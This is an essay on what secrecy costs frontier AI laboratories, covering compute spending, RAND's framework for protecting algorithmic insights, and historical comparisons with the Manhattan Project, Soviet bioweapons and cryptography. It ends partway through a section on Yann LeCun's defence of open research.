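# What secrecy costs a frontier AI laboratory, compared with past secret science

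## How frontier AI research works and what secrecy can cost it

A frontier AI laboratory is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These laboratories sell access to their models but disclose little about how they make them. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter listed their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed (*Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*).

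Secrecy of this kind can protect a lead over rivals, but the laboratory may also lose staff, outside help, criticism and the easy movement of ideas between its own teams. Nuclear weapons designers, biological weapons programmes and government cryptographers worked in secret long before AI laboratories did. Whether secrecy harms an AI laboratory more or less than it harmed them depends a good deal on how AI research works in practice.

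### From an idea to a released model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). People in the field also use "compute" to mean computing power in general.

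A better method can make the same compute go further. Take the optimizer, the rule that decides how far to nudge each weight. The usual choice is AdamW, and its core fits on a line:

new w = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here w is a weight, and m is a running average of its recent gradients (a gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest). v is a running average of the squared gradients, so the division scales each step relative to the usual size of that weight's gradients. The learning rate η sets the length of the step, λ shrinks the weight slightly each time, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different rule would work better. Muon, a newer optimizer, came from such an idea. It multiplies whole blocks of gradients by matrices, whereas AdamW rescales each number separately.

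The researcher first tries the idea on small models. The computing power used for these trials, before a full training run, is called experiment compute. Small runs take little compute, but their results can easily mislead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, because earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Much of the claimed gain came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one recipe that many of those papers had copied, a better learning rate alone doubled AdamW's speed. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse late in a run, so a researcher who stops early to save compute may pick the wrong one.

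The next question is whether the gain holds at larger scale. Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers carefully and found that the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. (A factor of 1.4, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain, means reaching the same performance with about 71% of the compute, ignoring a small overhead per step.) In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues found that the speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if they used the right rules to adjust the learning rate and the shrinkage term to the size of the model. With the wrong rules, the speedup quickly vanished. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a case in which optimizers that rely on the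 sign of the gradient beat AdamW on large batches of data but lost the advantage as the model grew.

To use Muon, then, a laboratory needs to know the scaling rules as much as the idea itself, and finding those rules takes experiment compute. These public tests also stop at sizes far below a frontier model. Anthropic met the same problem with a method for letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The method closed 97% of the performance gap in its test setting, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the company reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

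If the gain holds up, it goes into the full training run, which produces the model the laboratory means to release. The earlier experiments, often called "derisking runs" according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, are part of a much larger expense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These are shares of spending; experiments leave chips idle more often, so their share of the computation is probably smaller. The sample is only three companies and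 the estimates have wide error bars, but final runs took less than a quarter of the spending at each company.

Post-training follows, and covers everything that changes the model after the main run on large amounts of text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In another, the model practises on mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check. A growing share of recent gains has come from this stage. The laboratory then deploys the model. Engineers have to serve millions of requests quickly and cheaply, and users find faults that nobody saw in testing, which guide the next round of development. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental work of this kind: "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".

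Release also gives outsiders something to study. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not its makers publish how they trained it. Even if a model is closed, a rival can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude using over 13 million exchanges.

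### What an algorithmic insight is

The secrets a laboratory tries to protect in this work are called algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), from the research institute RAND, uses the term for novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better optimizer, a recipe for post-training and a trick for serving the model at lower cost. The term excludes weights, raw data and textbook knowledge. Drawing on a literature scan and 20 experts, the paper describes an insight by six properties, the first four of which affect how hard it is to protect.

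Size matters because smaller insights are easier to carry away in one's head. The AdamW update rule takes one line, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A new way of scheduling user requests is no use until the engineers who run the service have it. Medium is the form in which the insight exists, and there are often several at once. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who built it. Some of that memory is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgment that documents do not convey, such as a feel for when a run is about to go wrong. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem at length before it answered, but a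 subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace.

The other two properties affect how much an insight is worth. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, tasks and hardware. Training on human preferences transfers very well, so a laboratory that had learned the technique before its publication could have applied it to every language model it built afterwards. Shelf life is how long an insight keeps its value before something better replaces it, somebody leaks it or a rival finds it independently. AdamW has gone a long time without being replaced. Its basic form dates from 2015 and its current form from 2019, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) still treats it as the standard optimizer for training language models. But its inventors published it, so it has given no laboratory an exclusive advantage.

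Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey, so even a very valuable one may be easy to steal. Their example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Participants in their workshop thought the idea was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

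A laboratory therefore has to guard an insight differently from a file of weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. Its owner can put that file on a few servers, forbid copies on laptops and watch for large transfers. These measures don't help much with an insight that can be told in a sentence. The laboratory has to limit who hears it, which means limiting meetings, shared documents, conference talks and, at the strictest of RAND's five security levels, where people may travel and work. Because researchers need to talk to do research, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more for insights than for weights once protection gets strict.

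Anyone with the machines to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight helps only those with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, but they can keep using it in one model after another.

### Two kinds of secrecy and two kinds of loss

Outward secrecy means withholding research from people outside the organisation, while compartmentalization means withholding it from colleagues who do not need it for their own task. A laboratory can have outward secrecy without compartmentalization if it publishes nothing but lets every employee read everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the efficiency of another team's recipe depends on the data. In a laboratory without compartments, a colleague pastes her the whole recipe, whereas in a compartmentalized one she gets a summary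 that answers her question and leaves the recipe out. The summary is safer, but it takes longer to get and cannot help her with a question she did not know to ask.

Secrecy can cause two kinds of loss. Isolation loss is the research speed or quality that a laboratory loses by keeping a secret. Exclusion loss is what its rivals lose by not having the secret, such as the compute they use on experiments the laboratory has already run. An invented example shows why both matter. Two laboratories would each find ten improvements a year if they shared their work. One stops sharing and finds only eight, because fewer outsiders help it and check its work, while its rival, cut off from its results, finds six. The secretive laboratory is slower than before but ahead of its rival. If the rival instead rediscovers nearly everything and finds nine, the secretive laboratory falls behind, because it has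 lost two improvements and its rival only one.

The isolation loss can arise in several ways:

- Lost recruits. A researcher who wants to publish, or who needs a public record to get the next job, may go elsewhere or leave.
- Lost outside contributions. When a method is public, strangers extend it, write software for it and find uses for it, all at no cost to its inventor.
- Lost criticism. The weak baselines in the optimizer papers came to light because other people could rerun the comparison. Inside a closed laboratory only a colleague can catch such a mistake, and that colleague may have the same habits.
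- Duplicated work. Two teams that cannot see each other's results may pay for the same failed experiment twice.
- Slower internal exchange. Even where a request gets through, somebody has to approve it and prepare what the other team may see.
- Delayed products. If a release would give a method away, the laboratory may hold it back and go without the revenue and the users' feedback in the meantime.

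Compartmentalization causes most of the duplicated work and slow exchange of ideas, while outward secrecy causes most of the other problems. A laboratory can therefore share very little with the outside world and still avoid most of the duplication and delay within it.

Relative to what it denies rivals, secrecy may do more or less harm to a laboratory in frontier AI than it did in nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cryptography. Six features of AI research could affect the comparison. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory has the compute to run, losing outside ideas may hurt it less. But secrecy may hurt it more because AI researchers can leave for rival employers. Laboratories also build on outside tools and published ideas, which a secretive one can keep using for as long as others produce them. Internal compartments may do more damage where an improvement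 in one part of training depends on choices in another. Rivals soon catch up even if a laboratory goes to the trouble of protecting its secrets, which reduces the benefit of secrecy. Finally, AI systems now do part of the research, which could replace some of the human colleagues whom secrecy keeps away, or make the remaining human judgment scarcer and its loss more damaging.

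## What secrecy cost in nuclear, biological and cryptographic research

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the Soviet biological weapons programme and government cryptography each lost something different by working in secret, depending on the kind of work. The bomb project left the fullest record, including complaints from people who worked under its secrecy rules.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

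The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States. Its largest job was to obtain fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, kept the sites apart and kept most of their workers from knowing the project's purpose. He wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that "each man should know everything he needed to know to do his job", and no more.

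Secrecy towards the outside world started earlier and did the project little harm. American physicists voluntarily sent their uranium papers to a committee that advised journal editors whether to print them. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of 1945, that the arrangement worked, and that the papers soon stopped coming because most of the country's physicists had gone into war work. Many of the people who could have criticised or extended the bomb research from outside were already working on it.

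Barriers to sharing information between the project's own groups drew far more complaints. In December 1945 Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that an atomic bomb was possible, told a Senate committee that these barriers had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. According to Leviero's New York Times report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, they had kept scientists from connecting related facts. Szilard's "best guess" was that the bomb could have been ready by about the spring of 1944.

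He had already made the case at length in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime government research. He dated the damage to autumn 1940, when the authorities forbade free discussion between groups working on uranium. Two of these groups were at Columbia, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission and Harold Urey studied how to separate isotopes. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they had so little contact with Urey that they did not realise a bomb made from separated uranium-235 would be light. A few British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects, did realise it, and their government told Washington in mid-1941.

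That accounts for roughly nine months, half of what Szilard told the Senate. In his notes he also complains of problems that had little to do with secrecy. Money was short until December 1941, the Chicago laboratory had no authority to buy its own materials, and the Army hired an engineering firm that the scientists thought unfit for the job and took four months to admit the mistake. The barrier at Columbia also predates Groves by two years, so it is weak evidence about the effect of his rule. Szilard's forecasts were not always good. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors and the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge about an even chance of working, and both worked. He believed that freer discussion would have produced better ways of separating uranium, but accepted that nobody could say which ones.

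The senators invited Groves to answer. He replied most fully in his memoir, where he claims that compartmentalization made the project more efficient because it made people "stick to their knitting". He had some reason to worry about distraction. Edward Teller, who led the group working on the theory of implosion, became so absorbed in the hydrogen bomb that his superior had to replace him in July 1944. But compartmentalization could hardly have kept Teller from his own idea, which he had been promoting since 1942.

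One episode counts against Groves. Philip Abelson, working for the Navy outside the project, had developed a simple method of partly enriching uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, did not realize until the spring of 1944 that Abelson's product could feed the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge and raise its output. Groves then ordered a plant that used Abelson's method and had it within months. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson tell the story in *The New World* (1962), the official history. Groves had known of the Navy's work since 1942, so bad judgment as well as bad communication may explain the delay.

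How much any of this slowed the bomb depends on the supply of fissile material. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), Los Alamos expected in the summer of 1944 to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the following summer. Faster design work could not have produced more. Compartmentalization could delay the whole project if it hid the reason for building the production plants, which Szilard says happened in 1940. His estimate of an eighteen-month delay looks too high for the effect of secrecy alone, but the mechanism is believable.

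Secrecy could also endanger workers. In *Los Alamos From Below*, his memoir of the project, Feynman recalls that staff at Oak Ridge did not know that the purified uranium they were going to handle could start a chain reaction. The Army had worked out how much material a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a far smaller amount dangerous in solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem only because he insisted on a visit, which the Army at first refused. Officers then wanted Feynman to give the plant's engineers safety rules without the physics behind them. He answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and after five minutes' thought a colonel agreed to let him explain the physics. The engineers then redesigned the plant and did their own safety calculations.

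The scientific staff had much more freedom inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer let them discuss the whole problem and held a regular colloquium, over Groves's objections. He told Congress in 1945 that scientists' gossip was "the lifeblood of physics", according to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*. Feynman remembers that Niels Bohr, the most revered physicist on the site, sought him out before a meeting because he was the only person who would tell Bohr when an idea was crazy. About 7,000 people lived and worked at Los Alamos by the end of the war, including several of the world's leading physicists, and scientists at a laboratory like that can get a good deal of criticism from their own colleagues.

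### Feynman's computing group

Even at Los Alamos, many people knew only their own task. Young soldiers with technical training ran IBM punched-card machines to simulate how an implosion bomb would behave, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman took over the group in January 1945 and got permission to explain the work to them. By his account, they had finished three problems in the nine months before that and finished nine in the three months after.

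The records support a change of that size. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, puts output at less than one simulation a month at first and at twelve in total between April and July 1945. That later rate, about three a month, matches Feynman's figure for the period after the talk. If his figure for the earlier period is also right, the group became nine times as productive. Lewis reports a gain of about fourfold, with the time for a single problem falling from three months to about three weeks, but the three-month figure is uncertain because Archer has the first problem beginning in April 1944 and ending in May.

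Feynman's explanation, that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was", is harder to check because the group also got better machines and a new supervisor in this period. The machines included multipliers that could handle three numbers at once. Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had started the operation but had become so fond of experimenting with the machines that he neglected the staff. But these changes came too early to explain the jump by themselves. The new multipliers were in use from November 1944 and Feynman arrived in January, yet the group completed nothing in March, which is probably when he gave his talk.

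Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that machines no longer stood idle. The operators worked this out themselves after they learned what the work was for. They also began to work at night and found a way to correct an error by recalculating only the few cards around it. Telling them the purpose therefore probably mattered a great deal, although the approaching bomb test would have pushed people to work harder in any case. Running problems side by side raised the number finished without making any one of them quicker, and when a colleague wanted a result within a month, Feynman first told him that it was impossible.

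Nobody gave a similar talk to the hand-computing group upstairs, about 25 people, mostly women, who used desk calculators. According to Lewis, their supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into small steps on a form. This left the operators less room to improve the method, so a talk might have helped less.

Secrecy towards IBM caused Los Alamos very little trouble. Los Alamos could not tell the company where its machines were going or let it send a crew to install them, so Feynman, Frankel and a third physicist assembled them from wiring blueprints. An IBM technician whom the Army had drafted arrived two or three days later and finished the job. IBM later built the special multipliers, and in 1945 it opened a computing laboratory in New York to help. An outside supplier could help the project a lot without knowing the bomb's design, but the operators who ran the calculation every day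 needed to know more.

### What espionage was worth to the Soviet Union

The exclusion loss is hard to measure here because the secret got out. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides at once. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the historians David Holloway and Michael Gordin, explains why that design mattered so much. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but it needs a lot of uranium-235, and the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but plutonium does not work in the simplest design and needs an implosion bomb.

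The design of the American plutonium bomb reached Moscow from two separate sources, which reassured Soviet scientists that it was not a plant by American counter-intelligence. They copied it for their first test in August 1949. Soviet engineers also used the Smyth Report, which the US government published days after Hiroshima, as a checklist of problems to solve.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would have saved it between a year and a half and three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise concludes that the Soviet Union would have succeeded on its own within a few years. The Soviets successfully tested their own design, lighter and more powerful than the copied American one, in 1951, which fits these estimates. Spying could not have saved much more time, because the bomb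 required plutonium and the first Soviet production reactor started up only in mid-1948.

If Szilard was right, compartmentalization delayed the United States by about as long as perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet Union, though his estimate is much weaker than the Soviet one. The scarcity of fissile material limited the effect of secrecy in both countries. It gave the Americans some protection after the design had leaked, and it meant that a better exchange of ideas at Los Alamos could not have produced a bomb before the plants had produced enough fissile material.

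### Tacit knowledge in Soviet biological weapons research

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The programme had to hide its purpose from foreign governments, most Soviet scientists and many of its own staff.

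Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed former participants for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that this secrecy did heavy damage because the work depended on tacit knowledge. Living organisms vary, and small differences in handling can spoil a result. People learn how to adjust to this over years of practice, and they pass on what they know by working side by side. Teams hold part of this knowledge collectively, since no single person knows every step, and they lose it when their members scatter.

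The Soviet system kept research institutes, production plants and military laboratories separate, and security rules restricted what staff at one could learn from another. A plant might receive written procedures but have no access to the people who knew how to make them work. Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took over a product from the military. The documents were not enough, so experienced military specialists had to come and work with the plant's staff, and even then the transfer took years.

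Her account does not isolate secrecy as the cause. The programme also suffered from rigid hierarchy, political interference and rivalry between the military and Biopreparat, any of which would have hampered cooperation even in an open organisation. There was no open Soviet programme for comparison, and former participants may prefer to blame the secrecy rules. Still, the need to send specialists is difficult to explain if the documents contained everything that mattered. These institutes had trouble using their own government's papers, although Soviet bomb designers had gained a great deal from stolen ones.

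The benefit of keeping the research from others is even harder to judge. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and secrecy served more to protect the Soviet programme from exposure than to preserve a technical lead. The Soviet government accepted the loss of efficiency because the programme could not have existed in the open.

### Public-key methods, differential cryptanalysis and Clipper

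Cryptographers need almost no material, and a valuable idea may fit on a page. An argument for openness in their field dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of the system, so that only the key has to remain secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how this became the accepted view in computer security. They grant that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it, because hiding a system leaves its flaws in place and gives outsiders less chance to report them.

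GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept one of the most important ideas in the field to itself. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in 1970 that they could do without one, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns the message into a number m and computes

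c = mⁿ mod n

which is the remainder after dividing mⁿ by n. Anyone can do this, but the known way to turn c back into m uses p and q, and nobody has published a fast way to find them from a large n with an ordinary computer. Simon Singh relates in *The Code Book* (1999) that Cocks worked it out in his head one evening at home, where security rules forbade him to write it down.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related way of agreeing on a key in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a method closely related to Cocks's. GCHQ's lead lasted between two and six years, depending on which step one counts. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until 1997.

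The agency gained little from those years. Computers were still too slow and expensive to make the method attractive, and outsiders could not develop an idea they had never seen. Diffie and Hellman also described digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, whereas the early GCHQ papers dealt only with keeping messages secret. GCHQ could use the open researchers' results like anyone else once they were published, so it had mainly lost the credit and the years in between.

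Another secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, the American government's standard for unclassified data. By 1974 its designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, and they chose the substitution tables in DES to resist it. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference changes through the cipher. Some changes occur more often than chance would produce, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. IBM kept quiet about the attack after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, because publication would have weakened the country's lead in cryptography. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed what the team had known in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994.

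Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, some sixteen years after IBM had it. The delay hurt rivals such as the Japanese company NTT, which released a cipher called FEAL in 1987. Differential attacks soon broke early versions of it. IBM could not explain how it had chosen the tables in DES, so critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The strength of DES may also have helped keep the technique secret, since outsiders who studied the cipher had no obvious failure to learn from.

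The Clipper chip shows how a design can suffer from a lack of outside criticism. The American government announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in with a warrant. The chip used a secret cipher, Skipjack, and sent a field of data with each call from which officials could recover the key. The receiving chip worked only if a checksum in this field was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a device that used the same system and found that the checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try random fields until one passed, in well under an hour, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

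Five outside experts reviewed Skipjack under secrecy rules and found no serious weakness, and the cipher held up reasonably well after its publication in 1998. But Clipper's designers had missed a flaw in the escrow system around the cipher. The flaw defeated Clipper's purpose, and one outsider with a device to test found it within about a year. Clipper also failed for other reasons, mainly because many people did not want the government to hold their keys.

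In cryptography, few people needed to know a secret, and using the idea required no scarce material. Compartments seem to have harmed GCHQ and IBM much less than the loss of outside criticism and development did. It is hard to predict from these examples how long a secret will last, because Williamson's method stayed exclusive for two years and IBM's for sixteen.

### Secrecy as a shelter for risky projects

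Secrecy may also help research. Intelligence agencies produced the first reconnaissance satellites despite, or because of, their secrecy. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy inside an agency lets researchers test ideas their managers would have rejected.

Their model has a researcher and a manager in a public agency. A pilot study has a political cost k, such as the blame for wasting money, and putting the finished product to use has a cost c. Whoever authorises a step bears its whole cost, and the other person bears only a fraction x of it. Let λ be the chance that the pilot convinces the manager, and V the expected value of the product if it does. In the simple case where both people face the same costs, the manager will order an open pilot only if

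λ(V − c) ≥ k

because he will have to answer for the pilot and then for the product. The researcher will run the pilot in secret if

λ(V − xc) > k

because she bears the cost of the pilot but leaves most of the later cost to him.

As an invented example, let V be 10, c be 6, k be 2, λ be 0.4 and x be 0.25. The manager expects 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6 from a pilot that costs him 2, so he refuses. The researcher expects 0.4 × (10 − 1.5) = 3.4 and goes ahead. If the results are good, the manager approves the product, since somebody else has already taken the risk of the pilot. The two want the same outcome, and secrecy helps both of them. If the manager doesn't ask what she is doing, his share of the pilot's cost is only 0.5, which leaves him an expected gain of 1.1. If he found out, he would have to stop the work and would gain nothing.

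The model predicts that secret agencies will drop more of their ideas after testing but will occasionally get something radical that an open agency would never have tried. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two American programmes. One was MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, for which director Allen Dulles set aside $300,000 in 1953 without the usual financial controls. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb then had people drugged with LSD without their knowledge. Dulles avoided learning the details, which fits the account of a manager who does not ask. The case also shows that this mechanism can let abuses through. After about ten years, Gottlieb himself judged the methods too unpredictable to be useful.

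CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, is a better test of whether secrecy leads to valuable innovation, because there is some evidence of what an open organisation did with the same idea. The project began in the Air Force, where Secretary Donald Quarles underfunded it and forbade anyone to build even a mock-up without his approval. Its supporters then planned to announce its cancellation and continue it in secret under the CIA. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before the new arrangement was in place, and this changed American views of satellites, so either secrecy or Sputnik may have rescued the project. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case.

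Two cases chosen because they suit the theory cannot show how often secret research is worthwhile. The model also leaves out isolation loss, since it assumes that researchers learn as much from a secret pilot as from an open one and improve the product as much. Szilard complained that researchers learn less when their work is compartmentalized. Both can be true, because secrecy in the model hides a project from the boss, while the compartments Szilard described hid it from colleagues who could have helped.

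### The three fields and AI

The features that drove these costs differ from field to field. For frontier AI they are still open questions.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Severe: uranium-235 and plutonium | Moderate: specialised plants, but skill was scarcer | Almost none for a new idea | Does computing power limit progress as fissile material limited the bomb? |
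| Speed of feedback | Weeks or months for an implosion simulation; very few full tests | Slow, and results vary with the organism and the handling | Quick once somebody has an attack to try; slow proof that no attack exists | Do trial runs expose mistakes fast enough without outside critics? |
| Number of people who must know | Thousands worked on parts; far fewer needed the whole design | Whole teams, at several institutes | Sometimes only a handful | How many teams need a method to do their own work well? |
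| Reliance on outsiders | High for industry and materials; lower for ideas once the physicists had joined | Low for weapons know-how, though separate institutes depended on each other | High for criticism and new uses | Can a laboratory go on using outside tools and ideas if it shares little? |
| Ease of rediscovery | A few years for the design, if the material was available | Hard, even with written procedures | Two to sixteen years in the cases above | How soon do rivals find the same method? |

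## Three views of secrecy's cost in AI

People who know the frontier laboratories well disagree about how much secrecy harms them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a large laboratory can hide its methods with modest losses to itself and large losses to its rivals. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks secretive laboratories mainly slow themselves down. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that they have much worth hiding. The three were not all answering the same question, which explains only some of their disagreement.

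### Cheap for the holder, costly for the excluded

Aschenbrenner makes his case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted American laboratories to protect themselves against Chinese espionage, so he writes mostly about what a thief would gain. He assumes that better methods have done about as much for AI as more compute, and that they improve by roughly half an order of magnitude a year. Each year, in other words, the same result takes about a third of the compute. A rival whose methods are n years out of date would then need

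10^(n/2)

times as much compute to keep up. That is 10 times for a lag of two years and 100 times for a lag of four. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he put the value of those secrets at 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold.

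He also thought that the laboratories would soon run out of text to train on and would need a new method, such as having models learn from their own practice. A rival without that method would be stuck, however many chips it bought.

He has less to say about what the secretive laboratory gives up, but the argument is clear enough. Nearly all progress at the frontier now happens inside the laboratories, and academia is "surprisingly irrelevant". If so, a laboratory that stops publishing loses few people who would have helped it. It can also go on reading whatever others publish, as GCHQ could with the open cryptographers. Inside the laboratory, probably only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the basic idea, so strict rules would affect a small group. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms such as Jane Street as proof that a business can live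 this way. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. (They don't, however, sell a product that outsiders can question millions of times.)

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also thinks very small secrets can be worth a lot. In early 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was sure people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted more help from the government.

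In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei had explained how Anthropic guards such secrets. The company calls its efficiency improvements "compute multipliers", and it tells people about one only if they need it for their work. Very few employees could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He said that a company of a thousand people who all knew everything would be certain to have both a leaker and a spy.

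Anthropic then had about 150 people and had introduced these rules only in the previous few months. Amodei did not say how much they slowed its research. The company adopted them while competing with much larger companies, so its managers presumably expected the delay to be small, but they had little experience to base this on.

Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic published all its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He had told Patel that laboratories could compete for recruits by doing good safety research, and that Anthropic used to do so with interpretability. Letting some people publish may therefore make it easier for a laboratory to recruit while keeping other work secret.

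Quick experiments make it more plausible that a laboratory can manage without outsiders. Amodei learned the value of scale in his first AI job, at the Chinese company Baidu, by trying the simplest things he could think of on a speech recognition system. He added layers, trained for longer and kept seeing the same patterns. A researcher with enough computers can learn a lot this way without consulting anyone, whereas Los Alamos could not test a bomb every week.

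Aschenbrenner also gives a historical example. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements on graphite, which showed that it might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published figure to check his against, and they chose heavy water instead. Fermi had given up very little by keeping quiet. Aschenbrenner says the mistake doomed the German project, which is probably too strong, since the project had many other problems. The story also supports LeCun, because it shows how far a wrong result can mislead a capable group if nobody outside can correct it.

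Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it treats the American laboratories as one side in a contest with China, because they are also cut off from each other. If academia contributes little, a closed laboratory can do without it, but may still need ideas from other frontier laboratories, which have also stopped publishing.

### Secrecy slows the laboratory that keeps it

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to develop deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He defends open research at length in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google.

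He bases his view on how the field grew. He recalls that practically every mobile speech system used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition. The attention mechanism became known through the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him. Google's researchers then built the transformer around it, and their paper had about 700 citations before they presented it at a conference. People all over the world used the same free software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and could rerun and extend each other's experiments.

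This is good evidence that openness speeds up the field, but much weaker evidence that it benefits the organisation that publishes. Google published the transformer architecture, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

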